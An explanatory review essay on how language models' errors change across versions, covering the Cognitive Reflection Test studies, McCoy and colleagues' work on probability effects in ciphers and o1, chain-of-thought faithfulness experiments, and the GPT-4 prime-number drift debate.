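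To test whether a feature affected behaviour, the researchers weakened or strengthened it while the model wrote. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it discussed the massacre when they weakened the Communist Party feature. When they strengthened that feature, Qwen made strongly pro-government statements. When they strengthened the copyright feature in GPT-OSS, it refused to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, treating the recipe as copyrighted.

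This is stronger evidence than a pattern in the outputs, because the researchers changed something inside the model and saw its behaviour change. The evidence for Llama was more one-sided, since strengthening its feature made the model assert American superiority but weakening it had no notable effect. The feature can therefore cause such statements, but it may have little influence on Llama's usual answers.

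A single comparison can produce thousands of features, and only a few may matter. Some may also appear to belong to only one model when both have them. In a test on artificial data with known differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken's method found more of them than earlier designs did, but it usually produced more false positives.

Anthropic says that the method "does not determine" the features' origin. A developer may have trained the behaviour deliberately, or the model may have picked it up from its data.

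Searches that use only outputs reveal even less about causes. At best, they produce a hypothesis about behaviour that holds on new prompts, such as the Gemini preview's greater use of tables. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that explaining a change between versions also requires a hypothesis about what changed inside the model, which researchers can test by intervening on it.

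## Did ChatGPT avoid GPT-3's intuitive errors because it reasons differently?

Many psychologists divide human thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. If an old version of a model makes the mistakes that people make when they answer without thinking, and a new version doesn't, one hypothesis is that the new version has started to deliberate.

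In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) looked for this pattern in ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and in 455 people. Some of the models differ mainly in size. GPT-3-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5 come closest to being an old version and its direct successor, because OpenAI made the second by fine-tuning the first for chat.

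### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

The researchers used the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

Models had probably met the original questions in training, so the researchers prepared 50 new versions of each of the test's three types:

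| Type | Example, shortened | Correct | Tempting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together. The potato costs $1 more. What does the camera cost? | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| 2 | 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours. How long do 4 people need for 4 jackets? | 7 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | A bat colony doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days. When was the cave half full? | Day 59 | Day 30 |

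The researchers called an answer intuitive if it was the tempting wrong one and atypical if it was wrong in any other way. They ran all the models at temperature zero.

| | Correct | Intuitive | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-babbage | 15% | under 5% | over 80% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
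| People | 38% | 55% | about 6% |

The smallest models often failed to make sense of the question. GPT-2 XL, for example, answered that the bats would take 60 days to double in number. Babbage and curie got 15% right, but almost all of those were type 2 questions, where a model can be right by repeating the number that appears most often. The larger davinci models gave the intuitive but wrong answer more often than people did, while ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly did not give it.

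The mix of errors changed along with their number. Intuitive answers made up about 84% of davinci-003's errors but only 37% of ChatGPT-3.5's.

The change also varied by question type, according to a longer preprint of the study, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2023). Davinci-003 gave the tempting answer to every type 1 question and to 84% of type 3 questions, while ChatGPT-3.5 never gave it to either type. But on type 2, the share fell only from 56% to 44%, or from 28 questions to 22. In 19 of those 22 cases, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out some reasoning and still gave the tempting answer.

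The researchers repeated the comparison with 50 semantic illusions, which are questions that contain a false assumption. One asks which artist designed la Sagrada Família in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers reset it and asked where the church was. They counted the first answer as intuitive only if the model then gave the correct city, so ignorance can't explain the intuitive errors.

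Davinci-003 gave intuitive answers to 72% of the illusions, compared with 64% for people. The share of correct answers rose from 18% for davinci-003 to 74% for ChatGPT-3.5 and 88% for GPT-4.

### Changing the errors without changing the model

Almost all of ChatGPT-3.5's answers to the Cognitive Reflection Test included written reasoning, and none of davinci-003's did. To see how much this mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to each question for davinci-003. Its intuitive answers fell from 80% to 29%, but correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%. Atypical answers rose from 15% to 43%, because the model often set up the algebra badly or made mistakes in it.

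The added sentence also told the model to use algebra. An earlier version of the paper, Hagendorff and Fabi's *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), used the more general "Let's think step by step" on a different set of questions. With that prompt, 71% of davinci-003's answers were still intuitive. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the mention of algebra accounted for much of the added sentence's effect.

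The researchers then asked ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the shortest possible answer with no explanation. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88% (the paper also gives the first figure as 96%), and its intuitive answers rose from 0% to 10%. ChatGPT-3.5's overall accuracy did not change significantly, but the preprint's figures by type show large changes in opposite directions:

| ChatGPT-3.5, correct answers | Free to explain | Short answer only |
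|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 100% | 80% |
| Type 2 | 24% | 28% |
| Type 3 | 56% | 88% |

Writing out the steps helped ChatGPT-3.5 on the price questions but hurt it on the doubling questions. One reason may be that it made the doubling questions harder than they are. In the question about bats, it set up an equation with 2<sup>60</sup> and took logarithms, when it only had to subtract one day. It got that question right, but a longer calculation leaves more room for error.

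In a third experiment, the researchers gave davinci-003 examples of the same type of question, with solutions, before each new one. Its accuracy on type 2 rose from 2% to 92% after two examples. On type 3, it rose from 12% to 92% after seven, and on type 1 from 0% to 78% after 30. The model's weights did not change, yet correct answers mostly replaced the tempting ones, much as they did between davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5. As with GPT-OSS-120B's effort settings, such a change in answers does not by itself show a new mechanism. The examples may have led davinci-003 to process the questions differently, but if so, it was already capable of processing them that way.

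The model may not even have learned to solve the questions. In the preprint's list of type 1 questions, 22 of the first 29 share both of their numbers with at least one other question. Four of those have a total of $54 and a difference of $50, so the answer to each is $2. If the researchers chose 30 of the other 49 questions at random as examples, the prompt for one of these four would include at least one of the other three about 95% of the time, and the model could copy its answer. It could answer type 2 questions by repeating the time given and type 3 questions by subtracting one from the total.

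### Where the System 1 claim comes from

Hagendorff and colleagues say that the models' intuitive answers "can only stem from a system-1-like process". They are more careful about people, who may also reach the tempting answer by deliberating badly. They treat models differently because a language model computes each token in a single pass through its layers. According to the researchers, it can deliberate only by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back, so an answer without written steps must be a System 1 answer.

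This argument doesn't depend on the errors, because it applies equally to davinci-003's wrong "30 days" and to a correct "59 days" from GPT-4 with no explanation. The researchers accept this and attribute the newer models' correct short answers to well-developed intuitions. But if both versions use System 1 when they write no steps, the disappearance of the tempting wrong answers can't show a move from System 1 to System 2.

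The premise about architecture is also harder to defend now. In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) tested how much 18 models could work out before writing their first word. A typical question contained an instruction to reply in, say, Italian if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5 and in English otherwise, followed by an unrelated task. The model had to do both sums and compare them before it could choose a language. GPT-4.5 chose correctly about 75% of the time. When English was the right choice, the models averaged 86.5%, so they weren't just switching languages whenever a question had this form. Hagendorff and Fabi could not rule out shortcuts on some questions. Even so, a model seems able to carry out several steps in a single pass, so a lack of written steps is poor evidence that it didn't deliberate.

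Other researchers draw the line between System 1 and System 2 differently. The survey *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) presents GPT-4o as a fast, intuitive model and attributes deliberate reasoning only to later models, although GPT-4o is newer than the ChatGPT models whose written steps Hagendorff and colleagues had compared to System 2. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains deliberation on the Cognitive Reflection Test, in both people and models, as a learned habit of producing a longer chain of thought rather than the work of a separate system. Psychologists also disagree about how the two systems apply to people, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against treating them as sharply separate parts of the mind.

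The errors do support the narrower claim that GPT-3 followed a subtraction rule. In *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021) changed the total price in the bat-and-ball question to $1.20, $1.30 and $1.70. GPT-3 answered 20, 30 and 70 cents, which is what subtracting a dollar gives each time. In the earlier version of their paper, Hagendorff and Fabi removed the phrase "more than" from the price questions, and davinci-003 got all of them right, presumably because simple subtraction is then the correct method. One rule therefore accounts for the right answers as well as the wrong ones, as with Brown and Burton's subtraction bugs. But knowing that a model subtracts doesn't tell us whether it does so by anything like human intuition. Hagendorff and Fabi denied that intuition is ever a mechanism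 inside these models.

### Rival explanations

Better arithmetic can explain at most part of the change in ChatGPT-3.5, because most of the tempting answers need arithmetic too. To answer "30 days", for example, a model has to halve 60. The semantic illusions need no arithmetic, and accuracy on those rose just as sharply. Better arithmetic probably did help when the models wrote out their working, since davinci-003 often got the algebra wrong.

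A habit of writing out steps, learned in fine-tuning, does not fully explain why the newer models avoided the tempting answers. When they were forbidden to write steps, ChatGPT-3.5 still never gave the tempting answer to type 1 questions, and GPT-4 gave it to only 14% of them, while davinci-003 had given it every time. Practice in writing steps during training could still have improved the newer models' short answers.

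The follow-ups do not rule out that ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had seen many similar questions in training. New wording prevents a model from reciting the answer to the original question, but not from using a shortcut such as "subtract one from the total". Hagendorff and colleagues consider such exposure likely for the Cognitive Reflection Test, and the experiment with solved examples shows how quickly exposure could affect a model's answers. Asking when the cave was a quarter full would help to distinguish reasoning from the shortcut. The right answer is day 58, but the shortcut gives day 59 and dividing 60 by four gives day 15.

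Hagendorff and Fabi think exposure is a less likely explanation for the semantic illusions, which have little in common with one another. But the models could have learned a general habit of correcting people. The researchers point out that people rarely reply to a question by challenging it, so GPT-3's training text would have contained few examples of this. When they told davinci-003 to check the illusions for invalid assumptions, its accuracy rose from 18% to 54%. So it could already find many of the mistakes, and the human feedback OpenAI used to train ChatGPT may have taught the newer models to mention them without being asked. That would be a change in how the models respond to users more than in how they reason.

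### Altered questions and newer models

Models from developers other than OpenAI also gave the tempting answers. In the earlier version of the study, 56% of BLOOM's answers and 63% of LLaMA's were intuitive. But in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, which used other tests of human biases, most of the models' wrong answers were not the ones that people typically give. GPT-3.5 showed human-like biases most often, but in only 21.7% of its answers.

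Newer models still have some human biases too. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models' estimates of word frequency still showed signs of the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge things as common if they come to mind easily. But the models nearly always did much better than people on a logic puzzle that most people get wrong.

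The closest thing to a replication with altered questions compares checkpoints from a single training run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 variants of each of three Cognitive Reflection Test questions. They used these to test checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model family, measuring whether each checkpoint assigned more probability to the correct answer or the tempting wrong one. The models had to answer with just a number.

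The version with 7 billion weights mostly kept giving the tempting answer on the price and doubling questions. The version with 32 billion weights alternated between tempting and correct answers, even late in pretraining. A related test in the same paper shows how abrupt such switches can be. The model was given solved sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then had to solve one whose answer broke the pattern. Its accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while its ordinary benchmark results stayed stable.

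The developers introduced no new training method between these checkpoints, and the training data was in random order throughout. Even so, two neighbouring checkpoints can differ as much as davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5 did, and a third may reverse the change. Anyone who compares only two versions could mistake a temporary change for lasting progress.

Wen and colleagues suggest that general circuits compete with shallow ones the model learned early, and that recent training data may determine which kind produces the answer. They have some evidence for the role of data, because on the number-pattern test they could keep the model giving either kind of answer by continuing its training on text selected for that purpose. But their evidence for competing circuits comes from the model's behaviour. A checkpoint that did badly on one set of questions also often did well on another set of the same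 kind, so the swings don't look like a switch between two general ways of reasoning, though results on different sets moved together more in the larger model.

### The car wash question

A newer trick question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but walking is the tempting answer. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on versions of this question, and all except GPT-OSS-120B favoured walking under every phrasing.

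The researchers also varied the distance and compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop, where the car doesn't matter. In both cases, the models' preference for walking fell with distance along a similarly shaped curve. Needing the car lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount. The models therefore gave the car some weight, but treated it as one more reason to drive when it should have settled the question. Comparing the curves reveals more about the decision rule than counting wrong answers could, although it doesn't show how the models compute the preference.

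As with davinci-003, the right prompt can remove the error without any change to the model. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of several conditions. Claude never answered correctly when given the question alone. When Jo told it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right 17 times.

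A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same framework on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 trials. When the framework was part of two longer prompts, like those companies use in products, the model was right only 0% and 30% of the time. A tester who used the framework alone for Sonnet 4.5 and a longer prompt for Sonnet 4.6 would see accuracy fall sharply between versions, even though Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well when both had the framework alone.

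## Did training for reasoning change why models fail?

The Cognitive Reflection Test is designed to elicit mistakes that people make. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead worked out which mistakes language models should make because they spend most of their training predicting the next word of internet text. They then checked whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made those mistakes. A prediction made before testing is better evidence than an explanation found afterwards, because a researcher can adjust an explanation to fit whatever errors turn up.

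### Predicting errors from the training task

McCoy and colleagues made three predictions about tasks with only one correct answer, where probability shouldn't matter:

- Models will do better on a common version of a task than on a rare version that is no harder.
- Models will do better when the correct answer is probable text, such as an ordinary sentence, than when it is improbable.
- The probability of the input will also matter, but less.

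The prediction about answers follows from Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. Only one output fits a coded message, so a perfect decoder could ignore the second term. But an imperfect decoder treats several outputs as possible. Suppose it rates "owl" as fitting some coded letters nine times as well as "own", but "own" is 100 times as common at that point in the sentence. It will favour "own" by about 11 to 1.

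The researchers' main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". People use a shift of 13 in online forums to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common on the internet as a shift of 2. The same method decodes every shift, so a person who can decode one should be able to decode the others.

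GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3 (the one Julius Caesar used), but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% with a shift of 13 and below 3% with all the remaining shifts. Its accuracy with a shift of 13 also depended on the answer. It decoded 51% of sentences from news articles but only 13% of sentences made of shuffled, unlikely words.

The most convincing test predicted which wrong answers the models would give, as Brown and Burton's subtraction bugs did for students. It used ordinary sentences with one word changed to an unlikely one with similar spelling. One correct answer ended in "a bridge of their owl", but GPT-4 wrote "own". Both models produced the more probable sentence more often than the correct one.

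Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but only 32% in reverse. Sorting numbers served as a control, because ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on these, respectively, so the reversal itself does not explain the lower score on word lists.

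GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common in the web text that the researchers searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training data contained a different mix of documents, which is possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

### The same tests on o1

In 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems with a long chain of thought. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it several of the same tests. These were its results on ciphers:

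| Correct answer | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable | 13% | 47% |
| Probable | 51% | 92% |

o1 was much more accurate than GPT-4, but the gap in accuracy between probable and improbable answers grew from 38 percentage points to 45. GPT-4 made 1.8 times as many errors when the correct answer was improbable as when it was probable. For o1, the ratio was 6.6.

In contrast, the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks seemed to disappear. GPT-4 had formed 76% of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words but only 3% from the second letters. For o1, the figures were 100% and 99.9%.

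McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tests had become too easy to show a difference, so they made two of them harder. In one, o1 had to sort words that all began with "i", so it had to compare later letters. It did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the other, o1 decoded text shifted by 13 letters and by 12 about equally well when the answers were probable, but did better with the more common shift of 13 when they were less probable. The researchers concluded that o1 showed the same trends as earlier models, though task frequency had a much weaker effect.

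This comparison has the same problem as the one between davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5. The earlier models mostly answered without writing out steps, while o1 always wrote them, so the results mix the effect of training for reasoning with the effect of writing out steps. Written steps alone can help a great deal on tasks like these. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared answers with and without a chain of thought on 20 datasets and 14 models, and found gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic tasks. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

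### When the errors run out

The disappearing gap in the acronym test is an example of a ceiling effect, in which scores are so close to perfect that a real difference can't show. Suppose the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) are always a third as high on rare items as on common ones. An old model that gets 50% of the common items right will get 25% of the rare ones right. A new model that gets 99% of the common items right will get about 97% of the rare ones right. Rarity has the same effect on the odds for both models, but the gap shrinks from 25 points to about two, or two extra errors in a test of 100 items.

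Harder questions can bring the gap back, even in newer models. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) compared answers about ordinary database tables with answers about tables containing altered facts. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well with both when it only had to look up one cell. When questions required it to combine tables or reason further, the altered facts lowered its accuracy by 10 points at medium difficulty and by 19 points at the hardest level, from 77% to 58%. A test with only simple lookups would not have shown that the model's prior knowledge still interfered.

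Ceiling effects can also hide the benefit of reasoning. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Gemma4-31B scored almost the same with its thinking mode on and off on four tasks involving individual characters, and suggests that the model's written reasoning added no useful information. But the scores were already close to perfect, so even useful reasoning could have raised them only slightly.

#### Measuring effort

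Another way to compare tasks on which a model scores near the maximum is to count the tokens it uses. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users but reported how many tokens it contained. Although o1 was almost perfect on both kinds of acronym, it used far more tokens on the rare kind. It also used far more tokens on rare ciphers than on common ones. In the other three pairs of tasks, token use was almost identical. Improbable answers also tended to take more tokens than probable ones in all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues checked.

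But token counts are an imperfect measure of difficulty. The models in *Learning When to Think* (2025) tended to write longer responses on harder datasets, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that more complex tasks did not always produce longer reasoning chains. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), the first word of a response could greatly change the length, structure and accuracy of the reasoning that followed, even for the same question.

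A developer can also train a new version to write less, so comparing token counts for common and rare tasks within each version is safer than comparing the two versions' totals. If the old version uses 400 tokens on common tasks and 800 on rare ones, and the new version uses 200 and 400, both still use twice as many on the rare tasks.

### Three influences on one cipher

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) examines what limits a model when it does write out its steps. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B were asked to decode seven-letter words one letter at a time. The words ranged from ordinary ones such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", and each was encoded by shifting its letters 1 to 25 places along the alphabet.

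For most shifts, GPT-4 decoded no words without written steps. Writing out the steps raised its average accuracy to 32%, so an older model gained a lot from them even without o1's training. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so its errors on the cipher didn't come from an inability to do the arithmetic.

The researchers worked out what pattern each of four possible processes would produce:

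| Process | Predicted accuracy | GPT-4's results |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule-following | 100% at every shift | Far below 100% |
| Noisy steps | Lower when a letter needs more steps | Fell from shift 1 to 12, then recovered at larger shifts |
| Memorisation | Unusually high at the common shift of 13 | A spike at 13 |
| Preference for probable answers | Higher for ordinary words | At shift 13, 70% for the most probable words and 26% for the least |

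The recovery at large shifts makes sense if the model can move in either direction. To undo a shift of 25, it can go forward one place instead of back 25. For a shift of n, each letter then takes n or 26 − n steps, whichever is smaller, and this number is largest when n is 13. If steps were all that mattered, 13 would be the hardest shift.

All three factors affected GPT-4's accuracy in a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct answer while holding the others fixed. However, GPT-4 wrote only the result for each letter, so the steps within each letter are an assumption. The "noise" was also partly systematic. At shifts from 20 to 23, the wrong letters often matched what a decoder would get by moving the right number of places in the wrong direction.

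The clearest evidence for memorisation came from comparing GPT-4's written letters with its final answers. These are the counts for 100 words in each condition:

| | Probable words, shift 4 | Probable words, shift 13 | Improbable words, shift 4 | Improbable words, shift 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All written letters correct | 26 | 16 | 21 | 16 |
| Final answer correct | 53 | 70 | 8 | 26 |
| Final answer correct despite a wrong letter | 34 | 55 | 1 | 19 |

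For probable words, GPT-4 may have corrected a wrong letter by guessing a familiar word. That can't easily explain its results on improbable words, where it recovered from wrong letters 19 times at shift 13 but only once at shift 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for shift 13, the common shift, GPT-4 could also go straight from the coded word to the answer. The letters it wrote out were no more accurate at shift 13, so the spike there seems to come from this direct route.

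### How many items would separate steps from lookup?

A tester could look for noisy steps in other tasks by checking whether accuracy falls as problems require more steps. If each step fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, and the solver never corrects a mistake, its accuracy on a problem with k steps is 0.95<sup>k</sup>. A solver that looks up whole answers in a table would show no such decline, as long as it had stored answers to long and short problems equally well.

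| Steps in the problem | Accuracy if 5% of steps fail | Accuracy if 0.5% of steps fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 81% | 98% |
| 8 | 66% | 96% |

By a standard calculation, a tester studying a solver that fails 5% of its steps needs about 30 one-step problems and 30 eight-step problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a real decline in accuracy, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the longer problems have only four steps, the tester needs about 90 of each length.

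If a newer version's steps fail only 0.5% of the time, the tester needs about 290 one-step problems and 290 eight-step problems to detect the drop in accuracy. With only 30 of each, the drop would probably not show, and the tester might conclude that the new version had switched from working in steps to looking up answers, when it was only making fewer mistakes. Longer problems would solve this, because accuracy would fall to 67% at 80 steps, and about 20 problems of each length would then be enough.

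A decline alone doesn't prove that a solver works in steps, because longer problems may also be rarer in training data and so missing from a lookup table. And a solver that does work in steps might show no decline if it checks its work. The shift of 13 helps tell the two explanations apart because it needs many steps but is common, so they predict opposite results.

### Newer reasoning models

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested 18 models on some of Prabhakar and colleagues' ciphers. With a simple prompt, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini decoded 94% of the words at low effort, 97% at medium and 98% at high. GPT-4o decoded 80% and Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44%. But all the words came from the most probable group, so the test can't show whether o3-mini still does worse on improbable answers.

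When another prompt told the models to identify a strategy before solving the problem, o3-mini's accuracy fell to 72% at low reasoning effort, 31% at medium and 25% at high. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to answers in the wrong format. From the scores alone, the model would seem to get worse at decoding as it reasoned more.

They also report that GPT-4o often mixed up the positions of "s" and "t" in the alphabet when decoding a shift of 10. An example in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) shows the influence of probable answers in the same model. Asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, GPT-4o correctly explained that it had to move each letter back three places, then answered "ranker zlmqwe". It decoded the second nonsense word correctly, but replaced the first, "rakibo", with a real English word that starts with the same two letters.

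*CipherBank* (2025) tested a wider range of ciphers. Every model tested made many errors on names in two of them, including the Vigenère cipher, where the shift changes from letter to letter. This fits the probability explanation, because names are hard to guess from context, but the steps of these ciphers may also have been harder for the models.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Before testers can use a chain of thought to explain a model's errors, they need to know whether the answer depends on it. Prabhakar and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4 to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. Its accuracy fell to about what it had been without any steps. Telling it to think of the correct letter without writing it down did not help. GPT-4 therefore needed to write the letters out, even though it sometimes gave an answer that contradicted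 them.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, also controlled the training, by fine-tuning copies of a small Qwen 2.5 model to solve equations. One copy learned to write each operation, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", followed by the resulting equation. Another learned to write only the operations and then the answer.

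While the models worked, the researchers sometimes replaced the next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides. This doesn't change the solution, but a solver that follows its own steps has to take account of it. When they raised the chance of a replacement from 20% to 30%, the results were:

| What the model wrote | Correct answers at 20% | Correct answers at 30% |
|---|---|---|
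| Operations and resulting equations | 333 | 190 |
| Operations only | 473 | 428 |

The copy that wrote equations lost 43% of its correct answers, while the other lost 10%. Models that learned to write only operations were also no more accurate than a model that wrote no reasoning. Their steps seem to have had little influence on their answers. The copy that wrote equations did use its steps, which made it more accurate under normal conditions but more likely to be misled by a wrong step.

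Two versions could write plausible reasoning steps, and only an intervention like this would show that one of them depended on those steps. But the experiment used a small model trained for one kind of problem, so the result may not hold for large reasoning models.

In related work on larger models, Nadgir and colleagues restricted Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to the question and the most recent part of their own reasoning. Even when that part was less than a tenth as long as the average chain of reasoning, both models kept at least 90% of their usual accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most of what the models needed for each next step was therefore in the question or in what they had just written.

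### What kind of explanation is this?

McCoy and colleagues explain errors by the pressures of training, an explanation at the top of Marr's three levels. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, they say they don't claim that a model actually calculates the two terms in Bayes' rule. Many algorithms could favour probable answers, so their account predicts errors without identifying how the model produces them.

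The same pattern of errors in GPT-4 and o1 is weak evidence that they use the same algorithm, because different mechanisms could produce it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1's preference for probable answers might arise when it generates text, as in earlier models. It might also arise through a new mechanism, if o1 favours chains of thought that lead to more plausible answers when choosing between them.

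The account's predictions are also less precise for o1 than for GPT-4. McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's higher accuracy to training for reasoning. They think its remaining sensitivity comes from next-word prediction, which they assume was also a large part of its training. Because the strength of each effect is unknown, the account is compatible with almost any result between no improvement and complete elimination of the problem.

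A sharper test would start with one pretrained model and save checkpoints as developers train it for reasoning. Researchers could test every checkpoint on the same rare tasks and the same items with probable and improbable answers, let each write out its steps, and make the items hard enough that no checkpoint scores close to 100%. If accuracy rose but the ratio of the odds of success on probable answers to those on improbable answers stayed the same, the training would have made the model better at the task without reducing its dependence on probability.

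## What else can change a model's errors?

Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 seemed to lose its ability to recognise prime numbers. In *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June versions whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and told both to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half the numbers were prime and half were composite (divisible by a smaller number other than 1), so the June version did about as well as random guessing.

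Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that nothing showed it had become less capable. They objected that all the test numbers were prime. This was true of the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper, which used 500 primes. GPT-4 got 97.6% of those right in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites. The objection doesn't apply to the fall from 84.0% to 51.1%, which comes from this larger test.

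### A changed default answer

Narayanan and Kapoor also ran their own test on 500 composites. The March version almost always called them prime and the June version almost always called them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the default guess had changed. On a test of nothing but primes, such a change looks like the loss of an ability:

| | Primes right | Composites right | All right |
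|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Checks the last digit, otherwise answers "prime" | 100% | 67% | 84% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | about 70% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June version fits the explanation almost perfectly, since it called 987 of the 1,000 numbers composite. The March version fits less well. If it did as well on the primes as in the first version of the paper, it must have got about 352 of the 500 composites right, whereas a model that always answers "prime" would get none of them right.

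GPT-4 may have used a shortcut, however. About 67% of the composites in the test's range, 1,000 to 20,000, are even or end in 5. A solver that checked only the last digit, answering "composite" for those numbers and "prime" for all others, would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. Neither paper includes this calculation, but several of the published answers are consistent with the shortcut. GPT-4 correctly called 16,450 and 9,175 composite, but wrongly said that 4,323 was not divisible by 3. For 19,997, it listed every prime it needed to try and said that none of them divided the number, but it showed no divisions.

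The shortcut would also explain why the two tests disagree about the March version. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with any factor below 30, so checking the last digit could not identify any of the composites in their test.

Something did change besides the default answer. The March version wrote 638 characters per reply on average and the June version wrote four, because it ignored the instruction to think step by step. Chen and colleagues also tested both versions without that instruction, and on a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. (A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, again and again, eventually gives 1.)

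| GPT-4, correct answers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, told to think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Primes, not told to | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Happy numbers, told to think step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, not told to | 27.0% | 32.0% |

On happy numbers, GPT-4 got much worse with one prompt and no worse with the other. Most of the drop therefore came from the model no longer writing out the steps. To find out whether the June version could still do the task, a tester would need a prompt that made it write out the steps again.

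### Competence and performance

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behaviour is close to the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) define competence in a way that fits machines, as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions. Performance is how closely the system's behaviour actually meets that standard.

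A model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, it can identify most composite numbers by checking the last digit, without working out whether a number is prime. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical student who does well in arithmetic only because the tutor reuses questions and the student has memorised the answers.

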